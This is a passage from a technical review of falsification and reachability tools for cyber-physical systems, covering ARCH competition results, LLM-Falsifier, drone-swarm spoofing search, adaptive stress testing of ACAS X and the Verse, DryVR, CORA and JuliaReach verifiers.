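| Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian) | 1,131.7 (5) | 37.4 | 782.2 (6) | 32.2 |

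Khandait and colleagues declare no winner, which seems right. GLLMPro found a violation of AT1 on its first simulation in every trial but did worse than random search on AT54 and CC5. CRLFal, a newcomer that rewards a learning agent for each step that contributes to a violation, did well on all four. Ψ-TaLiRo's figures look worse than they should because its 1,500 simulations had to cover all of a model's requirements together.

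Simulation counts also exclude human work. The team behind ATheNA, a tool based on simulated annealing, reverse-engineered each model and wrote a hint for each requirement. For AT1, the hint correctly rewarded a high throttle and little braking. ATheNA still found no violation in ten trials, presumably because it kept trying inputs near full throttle rather than at full throttle.

### Language models as search engines

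GLLMPro's first-try success on AT1 matches the results of LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues published in September 2026. LLM-Falsifier prompts a language model for one input at a time. A parser extracts the signal names from the Simulink files, and the prompt combines these with the STL formula and the permitted ranges. The language model returns a list of numbers, the simulator runs them, and the result goes into the next prompt, which keeps the ten most recent attempts.

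For each attempt, the prompt includes the robustness value, some samples of the output signal, and the critical time, which is the moment that determined the robustness value. For the first transmission input above, the critical time is 20 seconds, when the car's speed was 119.6.

The researchers tested LLM-Falsifier with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini on 21 requirements and compared it with published results from the 2025 competition. They ranked the tools by successful trials out of ten, then by average number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 requirements, including two ties. On six, it found a violation on the first simulation in every trial. On four, it never found one, but its budget was 100 simulations, compared with 1,500 for the other tools. On one requirement for a magnet-levitation controller, it found a violation in only one of ten trials, while uniform random search found one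 in all ten, after 39 simulations on average.

The complete failures included AT51 and AT54. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute these two to the flat margins of the gear signal. The smooth input curves, which they took from Ψ-TaLiRo, may matter more, since random search also does badly on both requirements when teams choose their own signal shapes. GLLMPro falsified both in every trial with piecewise-constant inputs.

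An ablation study, which adds the parts of the prompt one by one, shows where the improvement comes from. It used the smaller gpt-5-nano:

| Information in the prompt | AT1 | AT6b | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered inputs and robustness values only | 25.2 (9) | 60.2 (5) | 12.0 |
| Plus signal names and the requirement | 1.4 | 50.7 (9) | 59.0 (5) |
| Plus output samples | 1.4 | 14.2 | 49.5 (4) |
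| Plus the critical time | 1.2 | 9.3 | 29.0 (7) |

On AT1, nearly all the improvement came from the names. On AT6b, where the search has to make the car go fast without revving the engine, the feedback on outputs helped most. On CC5, the extra information made the search worse.

The language model may well have seen these benchmarks in training, since the transmission requirements date from about 2015 and ARCH has published yearly reports on its falsification category since 2017. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues don't test for this. The ablation can't show whether it did, because names like "throttle" and "speed" would help the model whether it was reasoning about cars or recognising a famous benchmark.

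The counterexample for AT1 is easy to find, with or without knowledge of cars. Anyone asked to make a car go fast would press the accelerator and leave the brake alone. A program that knows nothing about cars could try holding each pedal at one end of its range, and one of the four combinations is the counterexample.

Another of the six first-try successes, on the levitation controller requirement NNx, supports the same conclusion. Uniform random search never broke this requirement in ten trials, but gpt-5-nano broke it on the first simulation every time, even with the prompt that contained no names and no requirement. It can't have reasoned about magnets from numbered inputs. More likely, its first guess is a regular pattern, such as every input at the same value, which random sampling almost never produces. That weakens the claim by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues that first-try success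 is essentially impossible for a purely numerical optimiser. Their results include a numerical tool, FReaK, that broke the F-16 aircraft benchmark on the first simulation in every trial.

Memorisation is also hard to reconcile with the failures on AT51, AT54 and the steam condenser benchmark, which are just as public. Familiarity could still explain part of the advantage on the middling cases, such as AT6b. A fair test would use an unpublished model, or the same models with misleading signal names and different limits.

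Fewer simulations don't always save time. With gpt-5-mini, each attempt on the transmission model took 82 seconds on average. On the combined requirement AT6abc, LLM-Falsifier needed 3.1 attempts, compared with 59 for random search. On those figures, random search is faster if one simulation takes less than about 4.5 seconds.

### Making each simulation cheaper

The other way to save time is to shorten the simulation. Sayom and Garcia (2025), in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, did this for a drone with an emergency parachute. The parachute should open within a fixed delay whenever the battery is low and the drone is in the air. A bug modelled on one in real drone firmware keeps the parachute shut when the drone is outside an altitude band, such as 60 to 80 metres.

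The researchers reduced the model to the parts named in the requirement. They kept two of the controller's modes, flying to a waypoint and deploying the parachute, and only battery level and altitude from the physical state. A full run took 24.7 seconds and a reduced one took under half a second, so 200 runs take less than two minutes instead of 82 minutes. The reduced model violated the requirement in 80 of 200 runs before the researchers fixed the bug and in none of 200 afterwards.

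These numbers describe the reduced model. Both models fail in the same way in one scenario, with one drone, one requirement and one bug, and this is the evidence that the reduced model matches the full one. The researchers knew about the bug when they chose which parts to keep, so the study doesn't show that they would have preserved it if they hadn't known.

An engineer who uses this method should replay every violation on the full simulator, because the simplification may have caused it. The engineer should also check at least a sample of the successful runs, particularly those close to a limit. The reduced drone model has no take-off or landing mode, so it can't be used to test what happens if the battery runs low during either. The 200 runs without a violation after the fix are evidence for the repair only to the extent that the reduced model includes everything that could stop the parachute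 from deploying.

### What a search without a violation supports

If the inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, a search that finds no violation can still put an upper bound on the failure probability. Suppose each random input has probability p of causing a violation. The probability that 1,000 runs all miss is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. After 1,000 runs without a violation, an engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.3 per cent. At this confidence level, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million runs.

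The bound on failure probability holds only for the input distribution that produced the runs. In the 2026 competition, uniform random search tried 15,000 inputs on AT1 under each set of rules and found no violation. This puts the failure probability below 0.02 per cent for a driver who moves the pedals at random, but a driver who floors the accelerator violates the requirement every time.

A guided search gives no such figure because each input depends on earlier results, so the runs are not independent. The search may also have used all its simulations in one small part of the input space. Guided search usually targets failures more directly than random search does, so finding none is some reason for confidence, but nobody can express that confidence as a percentage without further assumptions.

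Part-X makes such assumptions. It divides the input space into regions, fits a statistical model in each, and estimates bounds on the fraction of inputs that fail. For AT52, the second-gear requirement, with piecewise-constant inputs, its lower and upper 95 per cent bounds were both zero, even though it had found a violation in each of the ten trials. Random search needed 74 simulations on average to find one, which suggests that over 1 per cent of inputs fail. Khandait and colleagues report these bounds without analysing them in depth, and engineers should be cautious about relying on them.

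The steam condenser results show how much finding a violation depends on the tool. No tool in the 2026 competition found one, and Part-X again returned zero for both its bounds when it was free to choose the shape of the inputs. The comparison by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues shows that FReaK, which did not enter in 2026, had found a violation of the same requirement in all ten trials a year earlier, after 45 simulations on average.

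## Searching for violations among many agents

The search on the automatic transmission required choosing ten numbers. For ten drones with two inputs each and seven control points per input, there would be 140 numbers to choose. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be 16,384 combinations for one drone and about 10⁴² for all ten.

The robustness value also becomes less informative with many agents. If ten drones must all stay at least 1 metre apart, the robustness value is the smallest distance between any of the 45 pairs at any time, minus 1. Suppose the closest pair comes within 3 metres, which gives a value of 2. If the search then brings another pair from 40 metres apart to 4, the value is still 2, so hill climbing can't use it to detect that this pair is now close to colliding. An engineer could instead use a weighted average in which close pairs count most, but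 this average can be positive even when one pair has collided, so the engineer would still have to check every distance.

The usual remedy is to search over fewer numbers. Autonomous drones set their own controls, so the search can disturb one or two of them and let the rest react. Disturbing one drone reduces the 140 numbers to 14, although the search must also choose which drone to disturb. This approach can't find failures that occur only when several agents are disturbed at once.

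### Choosing which drones to test

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, disturb one drone's position sensor and look for harm to the others. Their two tools, both versions of SwarmFuzz, test whether the resulting position error can spread through the swarm's coordination rule.

The experiments simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones under two published control algorithms. The Vicsek algorithm flew the swarm to a destination past one obstacle, and the Olfati-Saber algorithm explored an area 300 metres square with 14 obstacles. Each combination of algorithm, swarm size and disturbance size had 100 missions from random starting positions. A test succeeded if a drone other than the disturbed one crashed or stopped making progress. Without a disturbance, no mission had a collision.

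A swarm of 15 drones has 210 ways to choose a disturbed drone and an affected one, and each simulated mission takes about two minutes. To decide which pairs to try, the first tool, SwarmFuzzGraph, uses a single simulation to build an influence graph, which represents how strongly each drone can affect each of the others. The tool scores the drones with PageRank. It starts with the drones that pass closest to the obstacle and matches each with its most influential partner. Gradient descent then adjusts the disturbance to bring the affected drone closer to the obstacle.

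SwarmFuzzBinary, the second tool, doesn't use a graph. For every pair, it compares a mission without a disturbance to one with the largest disturbance. If the affected drone passes the obstacle on the left in one and on the right in the other, some disturbance in between should make it hit the obstacle, and the tool searches for that disturbance by repeatedly halving the range. This works if the drone's path shifts gradually as the disturbance grows, but if the controller switches abruptly from one side to the other, the drone might never hit the obstacle.

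The table shows the percentage of missions in which each tool succeeded:

| Tool and control algorithm | Disturbance | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwarmFuzzGraph, Vicsek | Smaller | 21 | 36 | 54 |
| SwarmFuzzGraph, Vicsek | Larger | 49 | 59 | 74 |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Vicsek | Smaller | 28 | 42 | 83 |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Vicsek | Larger | 49 | 65 | 94 |
| SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber | Smaller | 61 | 87 | 97 |
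| SwarmFuzzBinary, Olfati-Saber | Larger | 75 | 99 | 100 |

SwarmFuzzGraph found no violations in swarms running the Olfati-Saber algorithm. Yao and colleagues attribute this to two problems: the graph misjudged influence in swarms with a different layout, and the gradient steps overshot the collision. The second tool found violations in most of the Olfati-Saber missions, so an engineer who had only SwarmFuzzGraph might have wrongly concluded that Olfati-Saber was the safer algorithm.

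On Vicsek missions, SwarmFuzzGraph needed on average between 6 and 7 search iterations for 5 drones, between 9 and 10 for 10 drones, and about 13 for 15 drones. Each iteration took two minutes, so the average search took between 13 and 27 minutes. SwarmFuzzBinary needed about four times as many iterations because it tries every pair.

Yao and colleagues tested SwarmFuzzGraph with its parts removed in turn, using 5 drones and the larger disturbance. Choosing both the pair and the disturbance at random succeeded in 8% of missions. Gradient descent with random pairs succeeded in 5%, the graph with random disturbances in 12%, and the graph with gradient descent in 49%. The improvement seems to come from the combination, since the graph alone barely beat random search. Yao and colleagues instead credit the graph with a tenfold improvement, from 5% to 49%. Their account of the same experiment on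 SwarmFuzzBinary is hard to use because they report that, on Vicsek, a version with only the pair selection found nothing, and also that it performed close to the full tool.

They trace the collisions to how the control algorithms balance three goals: reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and keeping the formation. When the disturbed drone drifts away, its neighbours move towards it to restore the formation. Vicsek gives the formation more weight than avoidance, so a neighbour can fly into an obstacle that it would otherwise have passed. Olfati-Saber puts avoidance first and lets a drone stop in front of an obstacle. The surrounding drones may then trap it there, and another flies into it. Two drones can also collide when their paths around an obstacle cross.

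Yao and colleagues argue that larger swarms fail more often because they are denser. All the swarms started within the same 50-metre range, so the experiment can't separate the effect of density from that of the number of drones. A larger swarm also gives the search more pairs of drones to try. If every pair failed independently and at the same rate, a success rate of 28% with 5 drones (20 pairs) would imply 97% with 15 (210 pairs). Pairs in one swarm aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the rising percentages don't necessarily mean each drone is in more danger. The missions also had fixed obstacles and no wind.

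### Growing a tree of partial simulations

SwarmFuzz simulates each candidate from start to finish. Sampling-based planning, which roboticists developed to find paths through cluttered spaces, avoids much of this repetition. A common version, the rapidly exploring random tree, works as follows:

1. Pick a random target state.
2. Find the state in the tree that is closest to the target.
3. Restart the simulation from there, apply a disturbance for a short time, and add the resulting state to the tree.
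4. Stop if the new piece of trajectory violates the requirement. Otherwise, go back to the first step.

Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) explain in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* that the disturbance can be another agent's action. For example, the tree could branch where a neighbouring robot brakes or turns. If 100 scenarios of 20 seconds differ only in the last 5 seconds, running them separately takes 2,000 seconds of simulated time, but a tree that simulates the shared first 15 seconds once takes 515.

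The second step is the hardest with many agents. Ten drones, each with three position and three velocity coordinates, have a joint state of 60 numbers, and it isn't obvious when two such states are close. Battery levels and modes make closeness even harder to judge. The simulator must also be able to restart from a stored state, which a closed commercial program may not allow.

Tree search suits requirements that a single bad event can violate, such as avoiding collisions. Elimelech and colleagues note that it doesn't suit requirements that the system must eventually fulfil, such as delivering a parcel, because every unfinished trajectory fails to satisfy them. According to *Sampling-Based Resolution-Complete Algorithms for Safety Falsification of Linear Systems* (2008), algorithms of this kind find a counterexample, if one exists, with probability 1 when run forever, but if they are stopped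 before finding one, the result is inconclusive, as with other searches. There is little evidence on teams of robots. Elimelech and colleagues mention earlier work on conflicts between several aircraft, but their own experiment tested a related planning method on a single car.

### Looking for likely failures

A reckless enough neighbouring agent can hit almost any vehicle. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the tested vehicle's lane at the last moment. They therefore search for the most likely failure rather than just any failure. This requires a probability model of the disturbances, including other agents' behaviour.

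Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a game of many moves. At each time step, the search chooses a disturbance and receives a reward:

- At every step before the end, the reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density. Adding these logarithms amounts to multiplying the densities, so the total favours sequences that are likely as a whole.
- If the run ends in a failure, the search receives a large bonus.
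- If the run ends without one, the search pays a penalty equal to the closest distance between the vehicles.

Lee and colleagues applied this method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their encounter model, learned from radar data on the whole US airspace, supplied realistic starting positions and pilot commands. The simulated pilots always obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and each later one after three.

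The prototype was a sealed program whose internal state the researchers couldn't read, so they let the search choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Because the same seeds always produce the same encounter, the search could return to any earlier point by replaying them. A tree search then devoted more simulations to the seeds that had led to high rewards.

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, while random sampling with the same computing time found none. The 18% figure is the search's success rate, so it is a poor measure of the danger to passengers. In nearly 6 million ordinary simulated encounters, a later prototype had a near-collision rate of about 1.7 in 10,000.

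Several of the failures depended on timing. In one, the system told the higher aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before its pilot reacted, so it began climbing from below the other. The system reversed the instruction too late.

The search also found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters in which three aircraft started on a circle, heading for its centre. Some of these failures exposed a fault that cannot occur with only two aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they fly around it. In rare cases, all three get conflicting messages and receive the same instruction, so they gain no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this fault and were working on it.

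In September 2018, the aviation standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS. Lee and colleagues say their results contributed to the certification case. Researchers have since applied the method to other systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning and found more probable failures with less effort. A later review, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), lists flight management systems and language models among the method's other uses.

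Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) return to several interacting vehicles in a successor study, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. A learned search policy steers two ships against a third, whose deliberately simple collision-avoidance system responds to one threat at a time by slowing down and turning to starboard. The policy sets up to five waypoints for each attacking ship, each with an angle and a length, so it chooses at most 20 numbers.

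The best-performing type of policy, which keeps a memory of earlier observations, caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic cases. Over five training runs, it averaged 66.8%, compared with 65.2% for a similar policy without memory. The difference is smaller than the spread between runs, so it is weak evidence that memory helps. The researchers scored the policies on the same 100 cases used for training, so the scores don't measure how well the policies would do in new traffic.

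They then changed the avoidance system to turn to port instead of starboard, and the trained policy's success rate fell from 68% to 19%. After further training against both versions, it reached 55%. An engineer who had tested the port-turning version only with the original policy might have thought it much safer, but most of the drop occurred because the policy had learned to exploit starboard turns.

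### Deciding whether a failure counts

A collision in simulation may be the fault of a neighbouring agent. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes near collisions in which a pilot manoeuvred sharply against the instruction before obeying it, and others in which an aircraft in level flight suddenly accelerated towards another just before they passed. Lee and colleagues thought the sudden manoeuvres were even rarer than their model predicted, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic alert that the simulator left out. They also warned that making ACAS X intervene earlier in such cases would cause more unnecessary alerts. Fixing every counterexample can therefore make the system worse in ordinary traffic.

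Engineers can constrain the other agents in several ways. A model learned from traffic data, like the one for aircraft, can be used to penalise unusual behaviour without forbidding it. Sitorus and colleagues had no such model for ships, so they limited each change of course to 30 degrees, required every new waypoint to bring the ship closer to its destination, and penalised abrupt changes of angle. Their ships move more smoothly as a result, but there is no evidence that real crews would steer that way, and the reward still pushes the ships towards a collision course. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) adds a formal model of safe driving, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, to the reward to steer the search towards more relevant failures.

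Another option is to run the system under test on every agent, so that a failure cannot be blamed on a badly designed neighbour. *Drivora* (2026), a platform for testing self-driving software, can run the same software in several cars, and its demonstrations include a deadlock between them. This setup leaves out human drivers, however, and the aircraft experiments show that identical systems can still end up in implausible encounters if the simulated pilots fly strangely.

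Even if the neighbour behaves plausibly, the agent under test may have had no way to avoid the failure. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an unsolvable test case provides no information about the quality of the policy under test. One way to check is to replay the encounter with another system in control. Lee and colleagues built this check into the search by running ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarding encounters in which only one of them failed, since the other system's success shows that the failure was avoidable. From 2,700 starting situations, they found 28 encounters in which only ACAS X had a near collision, from 10 of those situations. They found 39 in which only TCAS did, from 22 situations.

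If both systems fail, the encounter may still have been avoidable. An engineer could check by holding the neighbours' movements fixed and searching for any sequence of controls that would have saved the agent. If none exists, the engineer can learn little from the failure about the agent's decisions in that encounter. Even if one exists, the agent may not be at fault, since the search uses information about the neighbours' future movements that the agent didn't have. Holding those movements fixed is also unrealistic when the neighbours would have reacted to a different manoeuvre.

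Failures are harder to attribute when agents are supposed to cooperate. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as one caused by incompatible choices rather than one agent's inability to act well by itself. They test agents that learned from a shared reward, so two agents in the same situation should estimate about the same future reward. If one estimates 100 and the other 20, the method marks the starting state as worth simulating. In most of their experiments, this exposed more failures than random or genetic search alone. But they count a run as a failure when its total reward is unusually low, which they acknowledge can't show whether the agents miscoordinated or one of them acted badly.

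Constraints can hide real dangers. In one of the traffic cases of Sitorus and colleagues, the ship under test was much faster than the two attackers. Two of the three search policies kept to fairly straight courses and found no collision. The third, which tended to manoeuvre more freely, took a wide angle, turned sharply and caused one. A real ship might make a similar turn to avoid a fourth vessel, so the odd-looking path is not a good reason to dismiss the result. In the aircraft model, pilots always obey the instruction eventually, so no search over the model can find a near collision caused by a pilot who never obeys it.

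An engineer can reduce this risk by starting with strict limits on the neighbours and loosening them in stages. Collisions that appear under the strictest limits deserve attention first. A collision that appears only after the engineer allows very sharp turns may matter less, but the engineer should record it with the limits that produced it, so that someone who knows the traffic can judge how often such turns happen.

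## Computing every state the system can reach in a bounded time

Reachability analysis moves a whole set of states forward in time, so a single run covers every permitted starting state, whereas a search by simulation examines one trajectory at a time. With invented numbers, the computation for the two highway cars is simple enough to do by hand.

Both cars start in the right-hand lane. As in the early two-car script, the gap g between them starts between 9.9 and 10 units and shrinks by 0.5 per time unit. The rear car's position across the road, y, starts between −0.1 and 0.1, and the front car stays at y = 0. The rear car starts to change lanes when the gap is 8 units or less, moves left at 1 unit per time unit, and goes back to cruising once y reaches 2.5. A state is unsafe if g and |y| are both below 1. The time step is 0.5 and the horizon is 20.

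1. Start with the set g ∈ [9.9, 10], y ∈ [−0.1, 0.1], in the mode Cruise.
2. Enclose the motion over one step. At the end of the first step the gap is between 9.65 and 9.75, and during the step it takes values between 9.65 and 10.
3. Intersect the result with the switching condition. For the first seven steps the gap is above 8, so the intersection is empty. After the eighth, g lies in [7.9, 8] and every state meets the condition.
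4. Apply the switch. The mode changes to SwitchLeft, while g and y keep their values.
5. Repeat in the new mode. Five steps later, y lies in [2.4, 2.6]. Only the states with y ≥ 2.5 can return to Cruise, so the computation splits into two branches, one for those states and one for the rest, which switch a step later.
6. Test every set for overlap with the unsafe states. The gap can't fall below 1 before time 17.8, and by then y is at least 2.5 in both branches. The model is therefore safe up to the horizon.

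Li and colleagues define the two operations for Verse. Let F(x, d, t) be the state that the system reaches from x after time t in mode d. G(d, d′) is the guard for the switch from d to d′, and R is the reset. For a set S:

- Continuous step: Post_δ(S) = {F(x, d, δ) : x ∈ S}
- Discrete step: Post_d,d′(S) = {R(x) : x ∈ S ∩ G(d, d′)}

Verse applies the continuous step, then the discrete step, and builds a tree whose branches are the possible sequences of modes. The scenario is safe if no set in the tree overlaps the unsafe states for its mode.

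The continuous step, as written, gives only the states at the end of the step. A car at 30 metres per second travels 3 metres in 0.1 seconds, so it could hit a pedestrian during the step even if there is no collision in the states at the start and end. A sound tool therefore encloses all the states reached during the step, {F(x, d, t) : x ∈ S, 0 ≤ t ≤ δ}.

### Enclosing the motion over one step

If the motion follows a linear equation ẋ = Ax, Post_δ(S) is S multiplied by the matrix e^(Aδ), which a computer can calculate almost exactly. To cover the times within the step, a tool can join the sets at the start and end of the step with straight lines, then add a margin because trajectories curve. The margin gets smaller as the step gets shorter.

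Nonlinear equations rarely have such a formula, so the tool has to guess an enclosure and then prove it correct. Suppose ẋ = −x and x starts at 1, so x(t) = 1 − ∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds. The tool guesses that x stays in [0.8, 1] for 0.1 time units. If it does, the integral is between 0 and 0.1, so x is in [0.9, 1]. This interval lies inside the guess, so a standard theorem on differential equations guarantees that the true trajectory stays in [0.9, 1]. The narrower guess [0.95, 1] also leads to [0.9, 1], which is not inside it, so the tool cannot confirm that guess.

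JuliaReach uses a more elaborate version of this check, according to the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on nonlinear dynamics. It first computes an ordinary polynomial approximation, then adds an error interval and checks the result as above. If the check fails, it enlarges the error interval or shortens the step.

### How a box loses the link between two variables

The tool also has to store the set, most simply as a box, which gives each variable its own range. Suppose a car is weaving about the centre of its lane. In suitable units, its offset x and sideways speed v follow ẋ = v and v̇ = −x, so the point (x, v) moves in a circle and returns to its start after 2π time units. Both variables start between −1 and 1.

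After an eighth of a turn, this square has become a diamond with its corners 1.41 from the centre. In the diamond, a large offset occurs only with a small speed. The smallest box around it lets both variables range from −1.41 to 1.41, so it includes the state x = v = 1.41, which no trajectory reaches. A tool that stores boxes carries these extra states forward. Each eighth of a turn multiplies the box's width by 1.41, so after a full turn the box is 16 times as wide as the true set, which has returned to the original square.

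Shorter steps make this worse. With 16 steps per turn the factor is 72, and as the steps get shorter still it approaches 535.

A zonotope preserves the link between the variables. It consists of all points c + α₁g₁ + … + αₖgₖ, where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors called generators, and each α ranges from −1 to 1. The starting square has the generators (1, 0) and (0, 1). The tool rotates the square by rotating its generators, and a full turn gives back the original square. Uncertain inputs add generators at every step, so tools limit the zonotope order, which is the number of generators divided by the number of variables. When a zonotope exceeds the limit, the tool merges some of its generators, which enlarges the set.

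Zonotopes do worse at mode switches. Suppose the weaving car switches modes when x ≥ 1, just after the first eighth of a turn. The part of the diamond with x ≥ 1 is a small triangle, in which v lies between −0.41 and 0.41. A triangle isn't a zonotope, because every zonotope looks the same when rotated 180 degrees, so the tool has to enclose the triangle in a larger zonotope.

Star sets solve this problem by adding linear constraints on the α's. To cut the diamond at x = 1, the tool adds the constraint α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1.41 and leaves everything else unchanged. The cut is exact, but the tool then has to solve a small optimisation problem whenever it needs the range of a variable.

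A Taylor model describes a curved set with a polynomial and an error interval. If a car drives 10 metres in a straight line and its heading is uncertain by ±0.3 radians, its possible end points form an arc. The Taylor model x = 10 − 0.45a², y = 3a, where a ranges from −1 to 1, describes this arc to within 0.004 metres in x and 0.045 metres in y. A box around the same arc spans 0.45 metres in x and almost 6 metres in y.

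| Representation | Weaving car after a full turn in 8 steps | Range of v after the cut at x ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 16 times too wide | −1.41 to 1.41 |
| Zonotope | Exact | Depends on the enclosing shape |
| Taylor model | Exact apart from a small error interval | Depends on the enclosing shape |
| Star set | Exact | −0.41 to 0.41 |

Verse stores the sets of reachable states as boxes. Li and colleagues plan to add star sets and report that preliminary work reduced the diameter of the computed sets by up to 50% in scenarios with many variables.

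### Widening simulations into tubes

Verse can use several engines for the continuous step, and in most of its published experiments the engine is DryVR, which works from simulations. This approach needs a discrepancy bound, a limit on how far apart trajectories from nearby starting states can drift. If x₁(t) and x₂(t) are two trajectories in the same mode, an exponential bound has the form:

|x₁(t) − x₂(t)| ≤ c·e^(γt)·|x₁(0) − x₂(0)|

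The tool covers the starting set with small balls and simulates one trajectory from the centre of each. It then widens each trajectory into a tube whose radius at time t is c·e^(γt) times the radius of the ball. If the bound is correct, the tubes contain every trajectory from the starting set. A simulated trajectory that enters the unsafe region is a counterexample. If a tube overlaps the region but its simulated trajectory stays outside, the tool needs to repeat the check with smaller balls.

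Whether this works depends largely on the growth rate γ. With c = 1 and a ball of radius 0.05 metres, a rate of 0.1 per second gives a tube of radius 0.37 metres after 20 seconds. A rate of 0.3 per second gives a radius of 20 metres, which is far too wide to prove that two cars stay a metre apart.

An engineer who has the equations of motion can derive the bound from them. For ẋ = f(x), let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of f. If the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2 is at most γ throughout a convex region that contains the trajectories, the bound holds with c = 1. For the weaving car γ is 0, so two trajectories stay the same distance apart. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) describes C2E2, an earlier tool whose method for finding the bound preserves soundness.

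Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, deal with the case in which nobody has usable equations. A car's braking logic may be a clean piece of code, but the car's motion depends on hundreds of parameters and may exist only as a simulator. DryVR therefore fits c and γ to simulated runs. Taking logarithms turns the bound into a straight line:

ln(|x₁(t) − x₂(t)| / |x₁(0) − x₂(0)|) ≤ ln c + γt

Each pair of runs gives one point on a graph at each sampled time, and DryVR looks for a line that lies above all the points.

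The fitted line may be too low for runs that DryVR never sampled. *Road to safe autonomy* shows that, for a chosen fraction ε and probability q, drawing at least (1/ε)·ln(1/q) samples keeps the probability that the line is too low for more than a fraction ε of the starting set to at most q. For ε = 1% and q = 5%, this takes 300 samples.

Fan and colleagues found that 15 to 20 runs typically gave a bound that worked for nearly 100% of simulations. The theorem guarantees much less, since with 20 samples and q = 5%, the bound could fail for 15% of the starting set. They observed the high success rate in the systems they tried, which were mostly automotive, so an engineer with a different system can't assume it.

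Even the theorem's sample size looks too small. It is enough to test a bound that the engineer fixed beforehand, by the same reasoning that gives 3 divided by the number of runs for random testing, but fitting two numbers to the data usually takes more samples. To guard against this, the engineer can fit the bound on one batch of runs and test it on a fresh batch of the size given by the formula. The engineer also needs a bound for every mode. With five modes and q = 5% for each, the probability that at least one bound falls short of its guarantee could be as high as 25%.

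A safe verdict from DryVR is therefore a proof only if the fitted bound is correct, as Fan and colleagues say. They also assume perfect simulations, although they note that simulations with guaranteed error limits would do. Verse's proofs also depend on the fitted bound being correct whenever it runs on DryVR, as it did when it showed that three cars on a straight road stay a metre apart.

### Verse, CORA and JuliaReach on six benchmarks

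Li and colleagues compared Verse with CORA and JuliaReach on six problems from the ARCH competition. They measured precision by adding up the widths of the final set in all variables and dividing by the same sum for the starting set. Since every tool starts from the same set, a smaller ratio means a tighter result. The table gives this ratio and the run time in seconds:

| Benchmark | Variables | Mode switches | Verse | CORA | JuliaReach |
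|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space station structure (ISSC01) | 273 | No | 1.52 (10.8 s) | 0.65 (23.7 s) | 0.83 (42.1 s) |
| Coupled oscillators (CVDP23) | 4 | No | 1.08 (0.6 s) | 0.50 (297 s) | 1.01 (8.4 s) |
| Enzyme reactions (LALO20) | 7 | No | 0.03 (0.9 s) | 0.10 (154 s) | 0.05 (13.4 s) |
| Gearbox (GBX01) | 4 | Yes | 1,915 (10.6 s) | 17.6 (2.3 s) | 2.2 (9.7 s) |
| Predator and prey (LOVO21) | 2 | Yes | 15.1 (5.1 s) | 19.4 (17.5 s) | 1.1 (3.5 s) |
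| Spacecraft rendezvous (SPRE22) | 4 | Yes | 1.36 (36.1 s) | 1.43 (21.0 s) | 1.10 (117 s) |

Verse and JuliaReach both compute sets that contain every reachable state of the gearbox, but Verse's final set is almost 900 times as wide. The gear teeth collide repeatedly before they mesh, and each collision is a mode switch. At each switch, Verse puts a box around the part of the set that meets the guard. The box discards the dependencies between variables, and the next collision magnifies the resulting error. CORA and JuliaReach use zonotopes and Taylor models, which preserve most of these dependencies.

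Li and colleagues present speed as Verse's main advantage. In their figures, Verse was the fastest tool on the three benchmarks without mode switches, but at least one of the other tools was faster on each of the three with switches. Li and colleagues also cite CVDP23 as an example of Verse's better precision, although both other tools had a smaller ratio there.

Verse's ratio on LALO20 is the smallest of the three, but this may not mean greater precision. CORA and JuliaReach derive their sets from the equations. If Verse used DryVR here too, as it seems to have done throughout, its smaller set is not guaranteed to contain every trajectory.

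The measurements come from the 2023 version of the study, so the run times are out of date. In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach needed 0.4 seconds for the coupled oscillators and about 1 second for the enzyme reactions. Those times are close to Verse's, although the hardware and some details of the problems differ.

### The 2026 competition

Verse did not take part in the linear or nonlinear category in 2026, but the July reports show what current tools can do.

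For linear systems, the number of variables is no longer the main obstacle. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* on linear dynamics includes a model of heat spreading through a block, in versions with 125 to a million variables. CORA solved the 125,000-variable version in 20 minutes, but neither of the two tools compared solved the million-variable version. Both solved the report's gearbox model in about 3 seconds or less.

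Reachable states are harder to compute when the switching time is uncertain than when it is fixed. In a linear version of the spacecraft problem, the craft may abort its approach and must then avoid the target. When it aborts after exactly 120 minutes, CORA takes 11 seconds and JuliaReach takes 1.2 seconds. When it may abort at any time in the first 240 minutes, CORA takes 239 seconds and JuliaReach has no result.

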